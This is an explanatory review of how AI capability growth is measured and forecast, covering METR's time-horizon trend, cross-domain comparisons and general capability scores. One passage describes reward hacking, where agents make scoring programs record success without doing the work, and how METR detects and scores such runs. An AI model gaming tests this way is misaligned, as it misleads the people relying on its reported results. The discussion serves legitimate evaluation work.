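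METR treats each task's length as exactly known. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong contributor, reran the analysis with uncertainty about task lengths included. This widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. If all the timings were off in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. AI wrote nearly all the code, which is a reason for some caution, though the code is public.

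METR left out failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. It acknowledges in its note that including them would make the measured task lengths longer.

If METR has overestimated the length of every task by a factor of two, every horizon is twice as high as it should be, but the doubling time is unaffected because the line through the horizons has the same slope. An error of a factor of 2.3 moves the line by 1.2 doublings, or about five months at a four-month doubling time. Random errors also have little effect on the doubling time, because the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000.

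Errors that grow with task length are more serious. Suppose METR's timings are right for tasks of up to four hours, but tasks listed at 16 hours really take eight. An apparent rise in a model's horizon from 4 hours to 16 would then be one doubling instead of two, and the true doubling time would be twice the published one. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised this possibility. Since most of the long tasks have no human timings, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. The note's author still thinks such errors would have little effect on the trend since 2019, which is probably right because most of that rise was on short tasks. That reasoning applies much less to the recent doubling times of three to four months, which depend on the long tasks.

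ErnestScribbler identifies a related bias that would arise if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. The recorded times for those tasks would be too short, which would make recent progress look slower than it was. Nobody outside METR can test for this without more data.

### Does each doubling add the same difficulty?

Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but finds it strange to define a problem's difficulty by how long a person takes to solve it. A long, tedious job might be easy for a machine and a brief puzzle impossible. OpenAI found something similar with SWE-Lancer, a set of priced software jobs. A job's price should roughly track the hours an engineer would need, but it did not predict whether a model would succeed, and the METR note does not explain why.

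METR's own tasks do better on this point. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, found that human time strongly predicts AI success across the suite as a whole. They then tested a more specific assumption in METR's formula, that every doubling of length makes a task harder by the same amount. They replaced log₂ t with a spline, a flexible curve fitted to the data, and required only that it never fall as tasks get longer. In a second version, they also estimated each task's difficulty from which AI systems had solved it.

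The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that band, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both jumps are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

To check that the extra flexibility was not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both versions did better than a METR-style straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these systems' new horizons fell outside METR's original confidence intervals.

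This mostly affects how to read the earlier part of the chart. The best models passed the flat band before 2025, and their horizons change less. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the systems' estimated ability directly, without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. They do not dispute the exponential growth.

Their warning about longer tasks matters more for projections, because METR's earlier suite stops at about 30 hours and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond that. If tasks of 40 to 400 hours were about equally hard for AI, a modest improvement could multiply the horizon by ten within months. If difficulty rose steeply over that range, perhaps because week-long projects require some skill that day-long ones do not, the horizon could stall while the models kept improving. A straight-line fit would not predict either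 pattern, and a horizon of 1,000 hours is far beyond the longest tasks in the suite.

The choice of tasks could also make progress look faster than it is. The METR note explains that developers mostly write tasks that current models cannot do but that models may manage within one or two years. The developers try to be fair to both people and machines, but they may be choosing tasks that AI is about to master anyway. They would be less likely to write tasks that seemed hopeless, and progress on those could be slower.

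### Running out of hard tasks

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually passes and others that it usually fails. Its suite had few tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 usually failed. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a member of METR's staff, reports that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours, and that the model solved 14 at least once and four reliably. With so few clear failures among the longest tasks, the results were consistent with a wide range of lengths for the 50% point, which is why the confidence interval reached 66 hours.

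David Rein, a researcher at METR, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice the one for GPT-5.2, which came out only two months earlier, and many people took the jump as a sign of acceleration. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

Saturation can also hide progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* cites agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler (a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run), projects that would take people weeks or months. The results had faults, but they were better than the agents' measured horizons suggested. The projects were very well specified, so they are weak evidence about long tasks in general.

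Reward hacking, in which an agent gets the scoring program to record a success without doing the work, pushes the estimates up. METR looks for such runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review the suspicious ones. It also rewrote or removed some tasks that were easy to exploit.

How METR scores runs in which a model cheated can change the horizon a good deal. Suppose a model passes 50 of 100 runs on 16-hour tasks, but cheated in 20 of those 50. The uncorrected horizon is 16 hours. If METR counts the 20 runs as failures, the success rate is 30%, and with b at 0.6 the horizon falls to 6 hours. If METR discards them, the success rate is 30 out of 80, and the horizon is about 9 hours. Counting them as failures makes sense for someone who wants to know how often the model will deliver real work. But a model that cheated might have been able to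 do the task honestly, so discarding the runs may give a better idea of its ability.

Adding longer tasks reduces saturation but makes human completion times harder to check. Four attempts at a 40-hour task would take 160 hours of skilled work, and some would probably fail. METR is therefore likely to rely even more on estimated lengths for longer tasks, which are the tasks the newest horizons are based on.

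### The shape of the trend

The extrapolation so far has assumed that growth stays exponential. METR tested that assumption in the 2025 paper and found that an exponential fitted the models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity by a definite date. Those data end before most of the recent acceleration, so they can't establish the trend's current shape.

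Growth could also follow an S-shaped curve, which starts like an exponential and later levels off. This curve is often called a logistic too, but here it relates the horizon to the date, not success to task length. METR replies that it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and that fitting an S-curve to only its early part is unstable because tiny changes in the data produce very different ceilings.

METR is right that the data give no reason to prefer an S-curve, but they don't rule out one with a fairly low ceiling either. On an S-curve, growth slows in proportion to how much of the ceiling the horizon has already reached. Suppose the early doubling time was four months and the horizon is now 16 hours. The current doubling time would be 4.1 months with a ceiling of 1,000 hours and 4.8 months with a ceiling of 100 hours. METR's measurements are not precise enough to distinguish the two. But two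 years later, the horizon would be about 510 hours in the first case and 92 hours in the second, while a pure exponential would give about 1,000 hours.

Growth might instead speed up. According to the METR note, there is a good argument that an artificial general intelligence would have an infinite time horizon, since no task that people can do would be too long for it. If so, the horizon must eventually grow faster than any exponential. Forecasts depend heavily on how soon this acceleration appears. In a model from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, changing only the number that controls the acceleration can move the arrival of the first automated programmer between 2028 and 2050. There is little data on what that number should be, according to the note.

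Even with the right curve, a horizon of months or years is hard to interpret. All the tasks in METR's earlier suite were self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. According to the METR note, a three-year horizon could mean that an AI system can replace a person on a three-year project while getting the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. The suite had no tasks in which an agent works back and forth with a person, so its results cannot show which interpretation is correct.

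## Do different kinds of task improve at the same rate?

METR's trend comes mostly from software-related tasks, so it may not hold for other work. Chess shows how misleading a single field can be. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) cites a speculative calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that gives chess programs of the early 1990s time horizons of hours or days. Generalizing from chess would have wrongly suggested that other AI systems of that time could do a day of office work.

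The first systematic comparison came in July 2025, when METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks.

### Horizons from published scores

METR chose benchmarks for which it could estimate how long the tasks take people and could find published scores for many leading models. It then fitted much the same curve as for its software tasks. Where scores were available for each task, or separately for easy, medium and hard tasks, METR could estimate both the horizon h and the steepness b. Many benchmarks had only one overall percentage score, which is not enough to estimate both. For these, METR set b to 0.6, the average on its own suite, and found the h whose predicted average score matched the published one.

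Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of 1-minute, 4-minute and 16-minute tasks, and a model scores 60%. If b is 0.6, the model's horizon is about 7 minutes. If b is actually 1.2, the horizon is about 6 minutes, so assuming 0.6 makes little difference. But for a model that scores 90%, the horizon is 77 minutes if b is 0.6 and 29 minutes if b is 1.2, both well beyond the longest task. The shortcut works for middling scores but works poorly for very high or very low ones.

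METR also adjusted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions and, on some benchmarks, for human failures. People completed about 72% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of operating ordinary desktop software, so METR divided the human times by 0.72. Some of the human times are rough estimates. For one set of programming puzzles, a METR researcher estimated them from memory of his own interview practice, and for one set of mathematics problems, he timed himself on 28 questions. METR considers any single benchmark's result fairly noisy and puts more weight on the overall pattern.

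| Field | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics, software | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2–6 months |
| Computer use | 40–100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | roughly similar to software | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | not meaningful | not meaningful |

The entry for Tesla's horizon comes from *Cross-domain time horizon*, a LessWrong post that previewed the study.

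None of the fields showed clear signs of slowing, but their growth rates differed widely. The horizon for driving took several times as long to double as the horizons for the fields in the first row. *Think Fast* (2026) found a smaller spread when it tested language models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Their horizons doubled every 246 to 387 days depending on the category of task, but several categories contained few benchmarks, so the differences may be noise.

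METR's sample also leaves out most of the economy. METR points out that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that these benchmarks hardly test the main skills of either. The choice of fields may also be biased towards those where researchers expect progress soon, like the choice of tasks in METR's own suite.

### Why video length and price failed

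A time horizon only makes sense if longer tasks are harder. METR therefore dropped a benchmark from its main analysis if, for more than half of the models, doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28 (b < 0.25).

Video questions failed this test. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate of decline, its accuracy would fall to 50% only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes. But a person can skip to the relevant scene, so a question about an hour-long video doesn't necessarily take an hour to answer. METR also tried counting only the parts of each video needed for the answer. Doubling the length of those parts lowered GPT-4o-mini's success rate on 3,000 questions by less than one percentage point, an effect METR could not distinguish from zero. METR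 suspects that a question takes about the same number of steps to answer however long the video is.

The price of a freelance programming job did not work as a label for the task, for reasons METR could not identify. METR suggests reporting the share of the available money a model earns instead. Nguyen and Fithian similarly warn that human time may not be the best label for tasks in the physical world.

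### Has computer use caught up?

In 2025, people disagreed about why agents were so bad at operating ordinary software. *Cross-domain time horizon* guessed that models take in information well but act incoherently, while a reply blamed poor vision and mouse control. OSWorld's developers had found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of 550 sampled failures, which supports the second explanation. But agents did about as badly on WebArena, a test of website tasks where they could read the page's underlying text instead of looking at a screenshot.

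The results from 2026 suggest that both explanations were partly right. OSWorld's tasks take people about two minutes, and the best system scored about 42% in May 2025. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists a score of 86.0% for Claude Fable 5 by August 2026 on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the test. That is higher than the 72% people scored on the original, and agents can now mostly find the right button to click.

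Agents do much worse on longer jobs. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab, introduced 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim by following a policy document, matching emailed receipts to bank charges and dealing with a new email that arrives halfway through. Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, completed only 20.6% of these tasks. The agents mostly handled the clicking and coding well, but they forgot constraints, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped checks.

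METR's shortcut allows a rough comparison of the two tests. If every task had the median length and b were 0.6, Opus 4.8's score on the two-minute tasks would imply a horizon of 13 minutes, and its score on the 96-minute tasks would imply 20 minutes. These estimates are surprisingly close for such different tests. METR put the slightly older Claude Opus 4.6's horizon on software at about 12 hours, which is 36 to 55 times as long as those estimates. In 2025, the software horizon was 40 to 100 times as long as the one for computer use. By June 2026, then, the computer-use horizon had grown about as fast as the software horizon but had not caught up.

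The comparison has weaknesses. A task in OSWorld 2.0 counts as complete only if every checkpoint passes, and there are about 27 per task, so some of the gap may come from strict scoring. The human times are annotators' estimates. The results also don't follow METR's curve closely. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the tasks under 45 minutes, 17% of those between 90 and 137 minutes, and none of those over 163 minutes. A model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's curve would complete 92% of 45-minute software tasks, so even the shorter computer tasks are much harder for agents than software tasks of similar length.

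Scores have risen since June, but the newer results are partial scores, which give credit for each checkpoint passed. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra in early September, compared with 54.8% for Opus 4.8. Partial scores don't reliably indicate how many tasks a model completes. GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 49.5% and completed 13.0% of the tasks, while *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports that its largest model had a partial score of 53.3% and completed 21.2%. The gap to software may have narrowed over the summer, but without full-completion scores for the newest models, the size of the change is unclear.

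### Cyberattacks and self-driving

AI has improved at cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a system, about as fast as at software tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in November 2025 that cyber horizons were doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that they were doubling every 4.7 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it was too early to say whether the trend had become faster. For comparison, AISI calculates that METR's software horizons doubled every 4.2 months from late 2024.

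These are 80% horizons, and AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The limit keeps results comparable over time, but the results understate what the models can do. Without it, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Even with it, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, so the suite is now too easy to measure the best models precisely. The February estimate is more robust, since leaving out any one model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

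A second estimate comes from Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that used METR's method with ten security professionals. It found that offensive cyber capabilities had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. With a limit of two million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours. METR's software figure for Opus 4.6 was four times longer, but the token limit probably explains some of the difference.

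AISI also tests models on simulated attacks against whole company networks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second attack, which no model had managed before, in 3 of 10. The networks were small and undefended, so the results don't show how well such attacks would work against a company trying to stop them.

Self-driving has the slowest measured growth, at about 0.6 doublings a year, but the measurement dates from 2025 and covers only Tesla. METR counted an hour of driving without a disengagement (the driver taking over from the software) as success at an hour-long task. It took the average distance between disengagements from a website that collects surveys and app data, converted it to time using assumed speeds, and multiplied by 0.69. If the risk of disengagement is constant from minute to minute, the result is the length of drive with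 a 50% chance of no disengagement.

Drivers may switch the system on only where they expect it to work, which would inflate the horizon. A bigger problem is that METR thinks Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the data needed. *Cross-domain time horizon* mentions a claim of one Waymo disengagement every 17,000 miles, which would be a horizon of about 390 hours at METR's assumed city speed of 30 miles an hour. But the post says such claims aren't believable without a precise definition of a disengagement. The 20-month doubling time therefore describes only Tesla's system, and the best self-driving systems may have improved much faster.

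There is still some reason to expect slower progress on physical tasks. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that developers can run thousands of copies of a software environment in parallel and reset them after every failure. A robot or a car has to practise in the real world or in a simulation that may not match it.

### From a gap to a delay

A ratio between two horizons can be converted into a delay. If the stronger field's horizon is r times longer and both fields double every D months, then the weaker field is behind by

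delay = D × log₂ r

A field that is 50 times behind is about 5.6 doublings behind (log₂ 50), which is a delay of about 23 months if the doubling time is four months. Gaps of 40 and 100 times give delays of about 21 and 27 months. A field can therefore look hopelessly behind when it is only about two years behind, which is also how METR described computer use in 2025.

As long as both fields grow at the same rate, the ratio stays at 50. When the weaker field reaches one hour, the stronger one is at 50 hours, and when the weaker one reaches a 40-hour week, the stronger one is at about a year of full-time work. The weaker field can catch up only by growing faster, and a modest advantage closes the gap slowly. If the weaker field doubled every three months and the stronger one every four, the weaker field would gain one doubling a year on the stronger one and need more than five and a half years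 to catch up.

If the weaker field doubles only every 20 months, it doubles 1.2 times in two years while the stronger field doubles six times, so a ratio of 50 between them grows to about 1,400. The weaker field would take more than nine years to reach the stronger one's current level.

The same arithmetic gives a small projected profile, starting from the figures above and, for software, the 16 hours used earlier. The ranges cover only the uncertainty about doubling times.

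| Field | Starting 50% horizon | Doubling time (range) | Horizon two years later (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 16 hours | 4 months (3–7) | 1,000 hours (170–4,100) |
| Cyber tasks, with a token limit | 3 hours | 5.7 months (4.7–9.8) | 56 hours (16–100) |
| Computer use | 20 minutes | 4 months (3–7) | 21 hours (4–85) |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | 1.5 hours | 20 months (14–20) | 3.4 hours (3.4–5) |

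The first three starting points date from 2026, so those projections are for around the first half of 2028. Tesla's starting point is a rough one from 2025, and its shorter doubling time comes from the sixfold improvement over three years that *Cross-domain time horizon* reports.

The projected ranges for cyber tasks and computer use overlap too much to tell which will be ahead. Software's lead over computer use is more secure, because a general slowdown in AI progress would probably lower both. Software's horizon is about 11 times Tesla's at the start and would be about 300 times Tesla's two years later if the trends continue, making this profile much more uneven.

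The true uncertainty is wider than the table shows. The cyber row is probably too low, since the newest models beat the earlier trends and the token limit lowers the starting point. The computer-use row depends on a curve that fits the data badly.

### A rising tide in text tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT FutureTech, covers many of the occupations that METR's benchmarks leave out, and its results are quite different. The team started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in their jobs. They kept tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time, and wrote about 12,000 examples covering more than 6,000 of these tasks. Five models, drawn from a pool of 41, answered each example in text.

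Workers with relevant experience then gave more than 60,000 ratings on a nine-point scale. A 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits, an 8 meant that it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 meant that it was better. Overall, 60% of answers scored at least 7, and 27% scored 9.

The title contrasts two ways AI might spread through work. In a crashing wave, success depends heavily on task length, so improving models go quickly from failing at tasks of a given length to completing nearly all of them. In a rising tide, success depends only weakly on length, so models improve gradually at tasks of every length at once. Mertens and colleagues found a rising tide, with success rates only 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks ten times longer. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70%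 in the third quarter of 2025.

In this sample of text tasks, newer models brought broadly similar gains across job families, with a few exceptions. Occupations differed more in their success rates: the rate was 49.8% for legal tasks and 69.0% for written tasks in installation, maintenance and repair.

Mertens and colleagues also calculated a task-length doubling time of 2.7 months, which seems even faster than METR's trend. They don't trust it as a measure of progress, because their models' success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, so a tiny improvement in success rate greatly increases the task length that models can handle. With their slope, raising the success rate from 60% to 61% makes the task length that models can handle at 60% about 43% longer. With METR's usual slope (b = 0.6), it makes it about 5% longer. In METR's units, their slope is about 0.08, so METR's rule would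 have excluded their data along with the video questions. The failure rate, which halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, is a more useful measure.

The disagreement with METR is about the shape of the curve. When Mertens and colleagues fitted METR's data in the same way as their own, success fell four times as steeply with task length. They tested several explanations:

- **Very short tasks:** METR's suite includes tasks of a few seconds, but removing the shortest ones hardly changed its slope.
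- **Errors in the human times:** inaccurate times flatten a curve, but the typical time would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference.
- **Mixing models together:** with few exceptions, the curves for individual models were about as flat as the combined one.

They conclude that the kind of work probably matters most, because METR's tasks tend to have definite right answers while their own tasks are open-ended and involve a wider mix of skills.

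How the MIT study presents the work may matter just as much. Every example included all the information needed, and the models had to reply in no more than 700 words. A report that takes a person three days may involve two days of finding documents and asking colleagues questions. If the prompt already contains the documents and answers, the model only has to do the writing. As with the video questions, a task can then take a person much longer without adding many steps for the model. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the study excludes work that requires opening files, using software or going back and forth with other people, which is most of what OSWorld 2.0 tests. The raters may also have accepted some polished answers with mistakes that people would notice only when they used them.

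Mertens and colleagues project that, if the trend continues, models will complete most of these text tasks acceptably 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. They treat this as an upper bound, because growth in computing power may slow. Mertens also told Murray, in *How will AI automation hit*, that the success rates don't mean employers could or should automate the same share of tasks today. A forecaster would do better to extrapolate the success rate than the time horizon for written work that includes everything the model needs. But the MIT curve is probably far too flat for work in which an agent has to find things out and act on them over several hours.

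## Can a general capability score predict performance on a particular task?

Extrapolating each field separately requires several years of results from that field, and most kinds of work have none. The alternative is to project the overall capability of AI systems and use that to estimate their performance on a particular task. This works only if results on different tasks rise and fall together.

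A general capability score can usually predict how well a model will do on a particular benchmark. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) reports that models that are good at repairing real software also tend to be good at competition mathematics. It cites Ilić and Gignac (2024), who analysed 591 models and found that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variation across 12 benchmarks.

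Scores on different benchmarks probably rise together for several reasons. Bigger training runs and better data improve a model at nearly everything. Benchmarks also overlap, since almost every task involves following instructions and keeping track of several facts. And developers work on many abilities at once, so even two unrelated skills would both improve over the years. This last reason is a problem for forecasters, because a general score could track overall progress without showing whether a model is better at a particular task than others of its time. Similarly, children's height and vocabulary both increase with age, but a seven-year-old's height doesn't show whether she has a large vocabulary for her age.

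Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) helped to separate these explanations in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They predicted later models' scores on each of six benchmarks, using either a model's release date or its results on the other five. The root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight, was 14.6 percentage points with the date and 6.8 with the other results. A model's other results are therefore much more informative than its release date, and the correlation can't be due only to all scores rising over time.

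### One scale from many benchmarks

Two models often have no benchmark in common, because older benchmarks saturate and developers stop reporting them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solve this by giving each model one ability and each benchmark one difficulty, both on the same scale:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

- C is the model's ability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%.
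- α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as ability increases.

The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners use a similar formula to compare students who sat different exams. Suppose α is 0.1 for two benchmarks, X and Y. Model A scores 50% on X and 27% on Y, which makes Y 10 points harder than X. Model B has not been tested on X, but it scores 73% on Y. B's ability is then 10 points above Y's difficulty and 20 points above A's ability, so the formula predicts that B would score 88% on X.

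Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They chose every C, D and α to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The fit uses no release dates or computing budgets, so the steady rise in ability it shows over time comes from the scores and wasn't assumed. The predictions were typically off by about 10 percentage points. The paper doesn't make clear whether this error was measured on scores used in the fit or on scores held back from it, where errors are usually larger.

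The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same equation. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index. Its units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI now fits the equation with Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best estimate.

In one example, Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, which tests unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, which consists of visual puzzles. The two benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

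| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (α = 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. An error in the general score therefore matters more on a benchmark with a steeper slope. If a forecaster's ECI estimate is 4 points too high, the predicted score near the middle of the range will be about 8 percentage points too high on WeirdML and 20 on ARC-AGI.

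Difficulty matters at least as much. In Epoch AI's *interpreting eci*, a version of GPT-5 mini with an ECI of 142 scores 78% on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, which has much harder problems. To tell what level of mathematics an ECI of 142 corresponds to, we also need to know how hard each test is.

A general capability score is hard to use for predicting performance on the tasks forecasters care about most, the ones AI can barely do yet. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and a slope of 0.1, and the best model answers one correctly. If it had answered two, the benchmark's estimated difficulty would be 7 points lower. At the recent growth of 14 ECI points a year, one lucky answer would make the predicted date for AI passing the benchmark six months earlier. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest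 benchmarks, because few models have done well on them. If so, forecasts based on it would put success on those benchmarks too late.

### Filling in the missing scores

Researchers predicted individual results from general ability before the ECI existed. Ordinary scaling laws describe how performance improves as a developer trains larger versions of a model. These laws are expensive to test because they require training many models. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed *observational* scaling laws, which use existing public models instead.

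They applied principal component analysis to a table of models' scores on standard benchmarks. This gave the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models, followed by the combinations that explained most of the remaining variation. The first combination accounted for about 80% of the variation. They treated these combinations as measures of ability, which rose steadily with the logarithm of computing power within a family of models built in the same way. They then used an S-shaped curve to convert the abilities into a score on the task of interest. Pimpale and colleagues' 6.8-point error comes from a simplified version of this method that uses only the first combination.

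Observational scaling laws are less useful for models that don't exist yet. Researchers have to test a new model family on the standard benchmarks before they can place it on the curves. Extrapolating from an existing family avoids this problem but leaves out improvements in training methods, so it underestimates future models.

Sloth, another method from 2024, partly solves the problem. It assumes that a few underlying skills determine all the scores and that some model families turn computing power into those skills more efficiently than others. Once a developer has tested a small model, Sloth can predict how a larger one from the same family will do. This helps a company decide whether to pay for the larger model, but it doesn't help a forecaster interested in 2028, who has no small model from the families of that year to test.

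BenchPress, the method in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's paper, drops the requirement that every model take the same standard benchmarks. Any handful of scores will do. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23.3% of the table. They first convert each percentage score s to a logit, log(s / (100 − s)), because an extra point means more near the top and bottom of the range. On this scale, going from 50% to 75% is as big a step as going from 90% to about 96%. After putting every benchmark on a common scale, they predict a missing entry as

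prediction = overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂)

The model's offset measures how good the model is in general, and the benchmark's offset accounts for how its known scores compare with the average. The last term accounts for a model doing better on some kinds of benchmark than others. In that term, u₁ and u₂ describe the model, v₁ and v₂ describe the benchmark, and a computer picks the values that best reproduce the known scores.

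Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of a model's scores and predicted them from the other half, with a median error of 4.6 points. To imitate real use, they also predicted the scores of 27 newer models, using data from before each model's release and five of the model's own scores. The median error was only slightly higher, at 4.83 points.

These errors are small for such messy data. Running the same test twice can change a score by 1 to 3 points, and changing the software around the model can change it by more than 5. But a median doesn't show the worst cases, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose it partly because a few very large misses would have dominated an average. An error of 4.6 points also matters more for a system someone wants to rely on. If the predicted score is 95% and the true score is 90.4%, the system fails almost twice as often as expected.

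BenchPress fills in missing scores in a table of existing models and benchmarks. Each benchmark in the main study had results from at least eight models, and all 27 newer models already had some test results. Someone projecting a future model's performance has no scores for that model, and often no benchmark for the task.

### From a date to an agent's success rate

Pimpale and colleagues did attempt a projection. Their method first draws a straight line through the general scores of the best models of their time:

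general score = c × date + d

It then converts the general score into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve:

benchmark score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(e × general score + f)))

The method fits the line only to the leading models but fits the curve to all models, on the assumption that weaker models follow the same curve as the leading ones. Including the weaker models is the method's main advantage, because there are many of them and few leading models.

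If the ECI is the general score, a leading model with an ECI of 150 has an expected score of 18% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.1. If leading models gain 14 ECI points a year, the best one will score about 48% after one year and 79% after two.

Pimpale and colleagues tried two general scores. One was the first principal component, as in Ruan's work. The other was the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. They also tried using no general score, and they started each of these three options from either the release date or training compute. To test the six combinations, they sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted each combination to the earliest group, predicted the next, added that group to the data and repeated. The table gives the typical error for leading models, in percentage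 points.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through the Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through the first principal component | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Using a general score as an intermediate step reduced the forecast error by about a third at best, and in one case made it much worse. The ranking is uncertain because so few models were at the frontier. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the results are weak evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead. The six benchmarks also consisted mostly of questions that a model answers in one reply.

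Pimpale and colleagues forecast how agents would perform on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs, on Cybench, and on the machine-learning research tasks in RE-Bench. They used Elo ratings rather than the principal component because some leading models had no scores on the benchmarks it required. Because Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks in their simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one, they made two January 2026 forecasts for that benchmark, 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best available. For RE-Bench, their best guess was that agents would match the human experts' score around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

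Much of that uncertainty comes from having so few results. The interval also doesn't account for possible changes in how developers build models. Nearly all the data came from models that improved mainly through larger training runs, before developers began training models to reason at length. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts could be too low as a result.

In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) predicted agents' progress over hours of work on 71 research and engineering tasks. They first summarised each AI model's results on 29 ordinary benchmarks in five numbers. Their statistical model uses one combination of these numbers to estimate an agent's early score and another to estimate how fast the score rises with more time. They fitted it to the first part of each run, for instance the first 8 hours of 12, and predicted the rest with a typical error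 of 2.3 points.

By comparison, assuming that nothing would change after the early period gave an error of 3.1 points, and extending each model's own curve gave 2.5, so most of the accuracy came from having watched the agent for hours. A good start and steady improvement also seem to depend on different abilities. On formal mathematics, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had similar early scores and then diverged. On software and systems tasks, practical programming benchmarks better predicted the final score, while scientific reasoning benchmarks better predicted whether an agent was still improving near the end. Each category had only four or five models, so these patterns could easily change with more data. If they hold, no single score could predict both how well an agent starts and how much it gains from extra time.

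### What one number leaves out

A general score can account for most of the variation between models but leave out most of what matters when choosing between two leading ones. BenchPress's table includes very small models as well as the best of early 2026, and the small ones are worse at everything. Suppose that across all these models, differences in general ability give scores on a benchmark a standard deviation of 20 points, and particular strengths and weaknesses add variation with a standard deviation of 6. General ability then accounts for 92% of the variance (400 out of 436). Among leading models, the standard deviation from general ability might be only 4 points. If the one from particular strengths and weaknesses is still 6, general ability accounts for 31% of the variance.

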